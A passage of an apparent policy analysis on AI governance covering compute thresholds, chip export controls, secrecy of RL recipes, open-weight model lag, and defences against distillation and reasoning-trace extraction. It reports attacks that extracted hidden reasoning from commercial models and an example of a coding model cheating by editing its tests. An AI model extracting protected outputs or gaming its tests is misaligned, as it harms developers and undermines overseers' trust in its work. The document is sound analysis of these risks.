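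They would count only pretraining compute. They argue that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much, so including it would hardly change the total but would require a new measurement every time someone fine-tuned a published model. s1 supports both points. Adding its compute to Qwen's changes the sixth significant figure of the total, and tracking every fine-tune of a popular open model would be an enormous and mostly pointless job for a regulator.

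The argument that post-training uses little compute has become weaker for the biggest developers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as increasingly critical and resource-intensive since late 2024. If a company spends a large share of its compute on RL, leaving that out could put a frontier model below the threshold. It therefore makes sense to count all of a developer's own training, although this doesn't address s1.

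One answer to cheap improvements is a safety buffer. Davidson and colleagues suggest that protective measures should start before a model reaches the level considered dangerous, to allow for what others may add later. For a compute rule, this means dividing the threshold by the expected gain. If a regulator worries about models equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP and expects a fivefold gain, the threshold should be 2 × 10²⁴, which would have covered Qwen2.5-32B. If the regulator worries about 10²⁶ and expects a twentyfold gain, the threshold becomes 5 × 10²⁴, which would not have covered it. So the buffer can work, but its size depends on an estimate that nobody can make with much confidence.

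Another answer is that larger models can use the same improvements. If a fine-tune makes every model better, the models with the most compute stay ahead, and a compute threshold still identifies them. Davidson and colleagues note that many improvements work only once a model is large enough, and that step-by-step prompting tends to help larger models more. Zou and colleagues' results on command-line tasks fit this pattern, since their best fine-tune of an older Qwen model did worse than a newer Qwen model with no fine-tuning. Still, Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how the gains change with scale.

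How reassuring this is depends on the type of risk. If the danger comes from the most capable model, for instance because it gives one company or country an advantage, the ranking of models matters and thresholds work well. If the danger starts at a fixed level of capability, such as being able to guide someone through making a weapon, a model that reaches that level is dangerous even if others are more capable. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by how a model ranks against others. California's list of catastrophic risks is based on fixed levels of harm, but its compute threshold is better suited to identifying the leading models.

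The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ansari (2026) reviews this debate in *Beyond Training* and notes that every existing threshold ignores inference, but still considers thresholds useful for initial screening. The two sides still disagree about what to add to the thresholds.

### What each repair would have caught

The s1 case offers a simple way to compare the proposed fixes. A good fix would make the rules cover either the fine-tuned model or the original model, without burdening the many people who fine-tune models for harmless reasons.

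| Repair | s1's fine-tune | Qwen2.5-32B | Cost to harmless fine-tuners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all training compute together | Missed | Missed | Records of every fine-tune |
| Distillation clause with a $5 million minimum | Missed | Missed | None for small projects |
| Distillation clause with no minimum | Caught, if Gemini counts as a frontier model | Missed, unless its own teachers count | Rules for anyone who trains on such a model's outputs |
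| Trigger based on hazardous abilities | Depends on the tests | Depends on the tests | Testing, which can cost more than training |
| Rules on large developers | Missed | Caught, if the rules cover all of Alibaba's models | None |
| Training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and monitored clusters | Missed as a training run | Caught | Fewer strong models to start from; limits on research |

**Cumulative counting** closes a loophole for large developers, but it would put a fine-tune like s1 over the threshold only if the starting model were already within a few millionths of it. Heim and Koessler point out that the EU's version includes compute used to generate synthetic data. Google hasn't published Gemini's size, but even if it used 100 billion parameters for each token, generating 59,029 traces of 4,000 tokens each would have taken only about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

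**Distillation clauses** cover the right activity, but the minimum cost determines whom they affect. A $5 million minimum excludes every project in the earlier table of cheap reasoning models, while a clause with no minimum covers students and hobbyists. Applying a clause also requires proving where the training data came from, and deciding whether the teacher was a frontier model when its developer hasn't published its compute.

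As an alternative, Pistillo and Villalobos propose allowing for a tenfold reduction in compute when someone reuses a model. Multiplying s1's total compute of 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by ten gives 3.5 × 10²⁵, enough for the EU's systemic-risk tier. But the same calculation would put a customer-service chatbot in that tier if its maker had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on another model's polite replies. Multiplying only the fine-tuning compute would leave both models below the threshold.

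**Capability triggers** are the most direct solution in principle. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included something close to one. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the draft would have covered any model that could reasonably match the performance of one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The final bill dropped this provision. With such a trigger, a developer can't easily know in advance whether its model will qualify, and a fixed score on an ordinary benchmark goes out of date quickly. For example, a trigger set at o1-preview's AIME score would now cover Qwen3.5-27B before anyone had fine-tuned it.

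A trigger would need to use tests of hazardous abilities instead. Those tests are expensive next to a $20 training run, and the s1 team would have had to run them, or persuade someone else to, before publishing a mathematics model. Heim and Koessler would use compute to choose which models to test. That saves money, but at current thresholds it would have excluded both s1 and Qwen2.5-32B from testing. A public body could test a sample of popular open models below the threshold and include realistic fine-tuning in the tests. It would find some problems only after publication, when nobody can recall the weights.

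**Rules on developers** put the burden on a few large organisations and apply to everything they release. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, include this among several additions to rules on models. Such a law could require Alibaba to assess what others might do with Qwen2.5-32B, whatever the model's training compute, but the s1 team would have no duties. In a related approach, SB 1047's final text treated a lightly fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a derivative of that model. Fine-tuning created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

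For the s1 case, this looks like the best trade-off. It applies to the organisation that made the expensive contribution, while that organisation can still decide not to publish, and it places no direct burden on harmless fine-tuners. But it would miss a small company with a strong model, a possibility California's legislators flagged. A state or the EU would also have trouble enforcing it against a foreign developer that posts its weights online.

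**Much lower limits** would require far more government control. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a plan for governments that have decided further frontier development is too dangerous. They would ban training above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and verify that other countries were doing the same. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the paper is about keeping this option available.

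A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped the training of Qwen2.5-32B, but no workable limit would have stopped the fine-tune, which took 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about seven hours on a single H100. Barnett accepts that it is much harder to control a dangerous model once it exists than to prevent its training, since a model that took 10,000 chips to train can run on a few. The plan therefore depends on preventing anyone from training a dangerous base model.

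A compute limit also has to keep up with better training methods. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a developer could match Qwen2.5-32B within a 10²⁴ FLOP limit after about 4 to 14 months. Barnett therefore proposes also restricting research that raises general AI capabilities. Such a restriction could easily have covered the s1 paper, which showed how to make a published model much better at mathematics.

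These would be very serious drawbacks if the only concern were models like s1, which solve exam problems. A government might accept them if it thought the next base model could cause a catastrophe, which is the situation the plan is meant for. Puri's simulations suggest that the same approach would work badly against everyday misuse. Typical business and academic workloads, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing calls, needed more computing power than the disinformation, phishing and voice-cloning campaigns in the study, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the legitimate work.

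### What chip export controls still limit

Export controls apply to hardware, so they don't require anyone to classify s1 or Qwen. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later, and has revised them several times since. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that the controls use performance thresholds to decide which chips need a licence and also cover chipmaking machines. The controls alone can't show who ends up using a chip, whether a buyer has passed it on through another country, or whether a restricted company is renting equivalent chips in the cloud.

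Even perfectly enforced controls wouldn't have stopped a fine-tune like s1. Puri lists Nvidia's V100, an older data-centre chip, among those that US rules leave uncontrolled. At 40% of its maximum speed, a V100 would take about 56 hours to perform 10¹⁹ FLOP. One chip doesn't have enough memory to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way, but 32 could finish the job in about two hours. Real runs on old hardware would be slower and more awkward, though still cheap. Puri also found that ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, would provide enough computing power for all the misuse campaigns in the study.

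Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B, by contrast, would have taken about 1,000 H100s for 100 days at the same utilisation, or about 8,000 V100s. A large company could possibly do this with V100s, but the older chips use much more electricity for the same work and are harder to connect efficiently, and a frontier model needs many times more of them. Controls therefore make each new base model slower and more expensive to produce.

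Export controls also affect large RL runs. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with the original US rules. The United States restricted the H800 in 2023. A company with a modest supply of good chips could easily do a run of that size, but developers have strong reasons to make RL runs much longer. Copying a stronger model's traces can replace some of that work, which is why Anthropic says distillation undermines the controls.

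Over time, serving many users takes the most hardware. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, s1 needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 10,000-token answer. If a million people each asked it ten questions a day, this would take about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP daily, or 650 times what its fine-tune took. That would require about 190 H100s at 40% utilisation, and several times more in practice, because chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training.

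Reasoning models have therefore made one part of the controls more useful. Because answers are longer, a country with few advanced chips can serve fewer people or must give each person less reasoning. This supports Ball's view that the controls mainly restrict large-scale use. Ord adds that this use is harder to monitor because a developer can spread the work of answering questions across many smaller data centres, whereas a big training run benefits from having its chips in one place.

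The controls do very little to stop a single person who wants a capable model for a harmful purpose. That person doesn't need to pretrain a model or serve a million users, and can run a 32-billion-parameter model, compressed to use less memory, on a high-end Mac.

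## Deciding what withholding a reinforcement-learning recipe achieves

OpenAI kept its RL recipe secret when it announced o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek followed 130 days later with R1, which had similar scores, open weights and a description of the training. This is good evidence that keeping the algorithm secret is pointless, but the algorithm is probably the easiest part of a recipe to rediscover. R1 is much weaker evidence about the other parts, though many people took it as proof that secrecy about RL is pointless in general.

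### Which parts of a recipe are already public

The algorithm behind R1 was public before o1 existed. DeepSeek had described it, a group-comparison method, in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, and Alibaba used it for Qwen2.5. OpenAI's announcement of o1 revealed that RL on long reasoning worked at large scale, which would have been hard to hide while selling the resulting model. A week after R1 came out, Ball wrote that all the evidence suggested the breakthrough was fairly simple.

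DeepSeek published R1's algorithm and rewards but withheld the training data and some important details. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, applied the published algorithm to the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. Their model scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% after running RL on the same base model.

The ByteDance team then made several changes and reached 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. The last change replaced questions that gave no signal because the model's attempts were all right or all wrong. It brought the largest gain, 8 points. The missing know-how accounted for about 20 points, and the ByteDance team had worked it out within about eight weeks of R1's release. The team published its code and a set of 17,000 problems, so nobody else has to repeat the work.

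Some later recipes are even more complete. In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, released Olmo 3 with its pretraining data, RL problems, training code and intermediate checkpoints. Its largest model has 32 billion parameters, as many as s1.

| Part of the recipe | What anyone can get | What is still private or expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | R1's method and many published improvements | Recent refinements at the leading companies |
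| Reward | Checkers for mathematics and code | Reliable graders for work with no single right answer |
| Tasks and environments | Large sets of mathematics and programming problems | Most of the leading companies' environments for long computer tasks |
| Settings | Full details for 32-billion-parameter models, and R1's main settings | Settings for the newest and largest models |
| Infrastructure | Free RL software for clusters of GPUs | The engineering that keeps a much larger run stable |
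| Compute | Some developers' totals | The chips themselves |

Withholding a recipe for short mathematics problems now protects very little. Long tasks are different because each one needs an environment where the model can act and a way to check what it did. Zou and colleagues needed 1,535 environments for one fine-tune. The leading companies buy and build them on a much larger scale. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year.

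### What the 130 days measure

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag of open-weight models from the day a closed model first reached a given score to the day an open-weight model with that score became available. By this measure, R1 lagged by 130 days, counted from o1-preview's release.

The estimate of OpenAI's lead depends on which dates are compared. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview came out, and claimed that it matched o1-preview on the AIME. DeepSeek therefore had a working method two months before it published the weights. The finished o1 came out on 5 December, only 46 days before R1. But OpenAI must have had its method for some time before announcing it, so its real lead was longer than any of these figures.

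Models with matching scores can also differ in usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that the models that could do many of the tasks people pay for were GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models from summer 2026. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if this is roughly right, OpenAI kept a commercial lead for much longer than 130 days.

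Secrecy can't explain all 130 days, since open-weight models were already behind closed ones before o1. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Subtracting these lags from 130 days leaves 40 to 60 days that the novelty and secrecy of o1's method might explain. This is a crude calculation from one case, and the usual lag already includes the effects of ordinary commercial secrecy. Still, it suggests that OpenAI gained weeks or a couple of months by withholding the new method, while some observers had expected years.

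### How far behind open-weight models are now

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. They then averaged the gaps between the two dates.

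The average lag depends heavily on the word "significantly." Edwards and Emberson repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index, and they counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring it to have the higher central estimate instead raises the average lag from four months to six.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5 and 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out the previous November. On central estimates, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release. But each model's uncertainty range spans more than ten points, so Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro can count as equal under the looser test.

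Raschka's more recent figures look lower. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64. Much of the difference may come from measuring on release day. After that, an open-weight model falls one day further behind every day until a better one replaces it:

*average lag = lag at release + (days until the next leading open model ÷ 2)*

If a model starts 64 days behind and leads for 120 days, its average lag is 64 + 60 = 124 days, or about four months. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind as of 3 December. A regulator who wants to know how long a new closed model's abilities will stay closed needs the lag on release day. The average lag is better for comparing what is available at a typical moment.

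The lag seems longer for attacks on computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind comparable closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. The upper figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model with the necessary hacking skills can still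 stall if it loses track of a long plan.

AISI also warns that these results are not evidence about other abilities, and don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Two other reports support this caution. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI tested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models, even though it was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index.

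| Estimate | Abilities | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Leading models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | Leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average; 6 on the stricter test |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days at release |
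| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3, 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these figures probably understate the distance to the best closed systems. Edwards and Emberson point out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that companies don't always release their strongest models. AISI's testing is biased toward overstating the distance, because AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models.

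### Why a lag can't show what secrecy is worth

Measuring the effect of secrecy requires knowing how long the same rivals would have taken with the recipe, which nobody can observe. Their actual lag also depends on chips, data, talent, access to other models' outputs and when each company chooses to release its model.

US export controls don't prevent Amazon, an American company, from buying advanced chips, yet its Ergo model was about three months further behind than the leading Chinese model. So access to chips doesn't explain the ranking by itself. Amazon may have started later, spent less on Ergo or made less use of other companies' outputs.

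A change in the lag is just as ambiguous. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow to nine months, mainly because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation. If the gap widens, supporters of each measure will be unable to prove that theirs was responsible.

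The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guesses that Moonshot's model was six months behind overall, less than that in post-training and more in pretraining. If so, secret RL recipes weren't what held Moonshot back most. But he also thinks the model was partly distilled, and distillation could make its post-training look better than Moonshot's own RL would have.

The argument that secrecy matters little rests mostly on how often other teams find the same methods. Moonshot published a report on its own RL-trained reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same week that DeepSeek released R1. Researchers also change jobs. In mid-2025 Meta hired several researchers who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law can stop a new hire from bringing code, but the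 hire will still remember which experiments failed. A company that can train on a strong model's answers may not need the recipe.

These arguments work best for ideas that fit in a paper or in someone's head. A collection of thousands of tested environments doesn't leak that way, and a rival who knows exactly how the developer built it still has to pay to build another.

### How large frontier RL runs have become

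DeepSeek's post-training of R1 used about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining its base model. Later in 2025, the company reported in its DeepSeek-V3.2 paper that post-training had used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI said it had used ten times as much RL compute to train o3 as o1. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run RL for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". The developers reported these figures themselves and did not all measure the same thing.

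Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, though it labels this figure speculative. If half of that went to RL, the RL alone used more than a thousand times as much compute as all of R1's post-training. At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, Grok 4's RL would cost about $350 million, and real RL runs often use their chips less efficiently.

A published recipe for such a run would be of little direct use to a hobbyist or a small criminal group, because they could not afford to follow it. It would help the few companies that can, and some of those companies publish their weights, which would make the resulting model available to everyone. The risk from disclosing a frontier recipe therefore depends mostly on what the developer's best-funded rivals would do with it.

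Good settings can save a rival a lot of money. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare RL recipes. They found that the success rate of a stable run follows a curve:

*R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)*

*R(C)* is the success rate after using compute *C*, *R₀* is the starting rate, and *A* is the ceiling the rate approaches. *M* is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and *B* controls how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, *M* is 10,000 GPU-hours, and *B* is 1. It reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours and 56% after 100,000. Another tenfold increase in compute adds only about 3 percentage points.

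Many of the recipe choices tested changed how quickly a run improved but barely moved its performance ceiling. A rival that lacks those details can compensate by buying more compute. A few choices did affect the ceiling, such as performing the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision, which raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. More compute wouldn't make up for lacking that change, but it is small and another developer had already published it.

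Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and accurately predicted the rest of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from its early part. That run was about the size of R1-Zero's, so public knowledge covers RL at roughly the scale DeepSeek used in 2025. Only a few companies can know whether the same curve holds for runs a thousand times larger.

### What outsiders lose

Governments need this kind of curve to forecast what models will be able to do. Ball writes that when OpenAI announced o1, many observers assumed its method was years ahead of any foreign competitor's. A government that planned on that assumption would have been badly wrong by January. If it had known how simple the method was, it could at least have prepared for competitors to respond faster. Regulators also need to know how much compute goes into RL to apply a threshold that counts it.

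Withholding the recipe makes safety research harder even when a developer releases the weights. Researchers can study how the finished model behaves, but they can't easily tell which reward or task caused the behaviour. Suppose a coding model learns to cheat by editing its tests. A researcher who has only the weights can describe the problem and try to train it away. To test a suspected cause, they would need the training environments, so that they could fix the flaw, repeat a small version of the run and see whether the cheating stops.

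Publication also lets outsiders catch mistakes. Hochlehnert and colleagues could expose the inflated gains of several small RL projects because the teams had published their work. Peer reviewers' comments on the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, led DeepSeek to add information about its training data and the model's safety. Developers of closed models rarely have to answer questions from reviewers they didn't choose.

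The economic argument for keeping some secrets is that free copying weakens the incentive to invest. Bruegel accepts this but argues that AI also makes innovation cheaper, so companies still need some protection, but less than before.

A developer can publish some parts of the recipe and withhold others. The algorithm and general settings don't stay secret for long, and publishing them helps researchers a lot. The case for secrecy is stronger for environments that train a model to break into computer systems, because they are expensive to rebuild and teach a dangerous ability. The developer can also tell a government in confidence how much compute it used and how performance rose with it. That would give officials most of what they need for forecasting without helping competitors, provided the government can keep the information safe.

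### Using a five-month lead

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could find flaws in software and build complete attacks that exploit them. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). By late September, about five months after the announcement, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. This is a competitor's account, and Barry's estimate puts GLM-5.3 further behind. The lead came from closed weights and restricted access as well as any secrecy about training.

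Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the repair. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from patches that hadn't yet reached users. When a developer repairs its software in public, attackers can therefore study the patch and exploit the flaw before users install the repair.

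A hypothetical company supplies software to hospitals and has 150 days before an open-weight model can find the same flaws in it that a closed model can find now. The company spends 20 days searching with the closed model and 60 days writing repairs, and the hospitals take 45 days to install them. All the hospitals are protected by day 125, with 25 days to spare.

If the company waits until the open-weight model appears, the same work ends on day 275. The hospitals are exposed for 125 days.

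Now suppose the company starts on time and has the patch ready on day 80, but the slowest hospital takes 120 days to install it. That hospital is exposed from day 150, when the open-weight model comes out, until day 200, when it finishes installing the patch. If secrecy about the RL recipe delays the model by another 40 days, the exposure falls from 50 days to 10. The delay doesn't shorten the exposure if the company waits for the model before starting work, because the work then starts 40 days later too. Helping the slow hospital install the patch in 70 days would remove the exposure without secrecy.

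## Deciding whether to hide reasoning traces and police distillation

A rival that can read a model's reasoning traces may not need to know how its developer trained it. The s1 team didn't know how Google had trained Gemini, but it could read Gemini's traces and train on them. OpenAI and Anthropic now try to prevent this by hiding their models' exact traces and closing accounts that seem to be collecting outputs as training data. These measures can slow a company that wants to copy a frontier model. They would do little against a project like s1, which needed only 1,000 traces and could now get them from an open-weight model without anyone's permission.

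### Why a trace is so useful to a copier

In RL, a model may write 5,000 tokens and get a single score. If it trains on a teacher model's finished trace, it gets a target for every token, including those in passages where the teacher flags a mistake or abandons an approach.

Suppose a model is asked to fix a program that keeps crashing. Its final answer might be a one-line repair and a sentence of explanation. Its trace might show it testing whether the input file is the cause, ruling that out, and then finding that two parts of the program write to the same memory. A student model trained on the trace can learn how to look for other faults, as well as the one repair it would learn from the answer.

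The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers the copying of reasoning traces one of the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. This term often refers to training a new model on an existing model's outputs in breach of the developer's terms. The new model's abilities also depend on how many outputs the copier can collect and how much compute it has for training.

Traces don't include the graders and practice tasks that an RL run needs, but a copier can get some of those from the teacher even when the traces are hidden. Anthropic claims in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics to supply the reward for DeepSeek's own RL. It also says that copiers use frontier models to generate tens of thousands of tasks.

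Users of OpenAI's models see only a summary of the model's reasoning. The model may need the exact reasoning later in the conversation, so OpenAI sends an encrypted copy to the user's software, which returns it with each new request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that this saves OpenAI from storing the reasoning itself. Outside researchers still extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in mid-2026, and the companies have since patched the flaws.

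The developer of an open-weight model can't hide the model's reasoning traces, because users can run it on their computers. Hiding a closed model's traces therefore protects only its advantage as a teacher over the best open-weight model. For s1's questions, the open-weight R1 was already a better teacher than Gemini.

### What exact traces added in OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) reports an experiment on how much a copier gains from exact reasoning traces. The teacher was an "Astra-class" model, roughly as capable as OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, and it worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student on this work. One copy saw what an ordinary user would see, including summaries of the reasoning, and the other saw the exact traces. Both then went through a light round of RL.

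OpenAI gave the students two cybersecurity tests before and after the RL. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components. The scores below, in per cent, are for the largest amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed, about 520,000 tokens. They come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report on the study.

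| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After SFT | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After SFT and RL | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After SFT | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After SFT and RL | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student with exact traces did better in all four comparisons. The teacher had done only authorised, defensive work, yet its exact traces prepared a student better for a test of attacking software. A developer that blocks requests for help with attacks could therefore still pass on some skill at attacking software through traces of harmless work.

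The advantage of exact traces was narrower than the table suggests. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish report on the same study, explains that after RL the student trained on exact traces led only at the largest token budget, and the student trained on summaries did better at smaller ones. With about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the one trained on exact traces scored 13.6%, possibly because exact traces teach a student to work at length, so it runs out of tokens when the budget is small.

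The largest budget probably matters most for security, because an attacker can choose it. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, 520,000 tokens cost about a dollar. Someone building a cheap assistant for everyday use might be better off with the summaries.

RL raised scores more than exact traces did. At the largest budget, the student with summaries and RL scored 26.2% and 30.6% on the two tests, while the student with exact traces and no RL scored 20.3% and 13.3%. A copier that can run a little RL can therefore make up for losing the exact traces, although it would do better with both. When both students had RL, the one trained on summaries reached 73% of the score of the one trained on exact traces on one test and 80% on the other.

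OpenAI concludes that protecting its traces can limit how much cyber capability others copy. The results support a modest version of that claim. They come from one student model and one training procedure, and OpenAI ran the experiment itself and has a commercial reason to hide its traces. It plans to repeat the test with other students and procedures. Until then, a developer should expect hiding traces to make copies of its model weaker, but shouldn't count on it to prevent a competitor from gaining an ability.

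### What the protection costs legitimate users

OpenAI also tested its defences by having six models attack its systems automatically, adjusting their approach based on the results. Attempts to recover the reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

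If attempts were independent and each successful one yielded one usable trace, collecting 1,000 traces would have taken about 1,900 attempts at the old 54.0% success rate and would take 500,000 at the new 0.2% rate. That many suspicious requests would give OpenAI plenty of chances to notice. Both rates come from OpenAI's own tests, though, and new attacks could succeed more often than the ones it tried.

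Some of this protection burdens honest customers. Developers of long-running agents often shorten or summarise the earlier part of a conversation to save money. With OpenAI's newest models, this makes the system discard the reasoning that came after the changed part. The model then has to think again, which costs more, takes longer and can produce worse answers, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI offers a compression tool that avoids the problem. The company also now requires resellers of direct access to its models to get approval first.

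Anthropic announced similar defences on 12 October and has published more about their downsides. It claims that they cut the reasoning extracted through its own platform by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, and that they wrongly block under 0.1% of legitimate requests. For a service with 10 million legitimate requests a day, that could still mean nearly 10,000 wrongly blocked daily. Anthropic charges for blocked requests, which it acknowledges is a drawback. OpenAI's document doesn't give a rate of wrongful blocking.

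O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, a developer's blog post, shares Willison's objection to charging for hidden tokens and adds that users need to see those tokens to supervise autonomous agents. He writes that a trace isn't always reliable but often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, so a customer can stop the agent before it deletes something.

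Customers lose oversight of agents when reasoning traces are hidden, and the loss grows as they give agents longer tasks. A summary may be enough to spot an agent working on the wrong files, but the customer has to trust that the summary includes the important step. A provider could restore most of the oversight for vetted customers and safety researchers by giving them exact traces under contract, though traces could then leak from any of them.

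No defence prevents distillation completely, because a model's answers can also be used as training data. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which the outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate. The paper models this as a game between a teacher that must remain useful and a student that adapts by giving more weight to the most valuable examples.

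### The campaigns that companies have reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month, OpenAI told the US Congress that DeepSeek seemed to be trying to distil American models. More accusations followed, most of them involving Moonshot.

| Reported in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Claimed scale |
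|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba's Qwen lab | The "largest known distillation attack" on Anthropic |
| September | Anthropic | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 customer requests relayed in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts |
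| September | OpenAI | People associated with Moonshot, and possibly others | 16,000 attempts to extract reasoning on 24 and 25 July, from over 4,000 users |

Every row is a company's account of what it found in its own records. Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It also says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched some of Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Nobody outside Anthropic can check these claims, because it holds the records.

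OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign in July that the company stopped by the 28th. The 16,000 requests were attempts, and OpenAI hasn't said how many succeeded. The operators didn't break the company's encryption or get into stored conversations, and OpenAI isn't sure that they were all working together.

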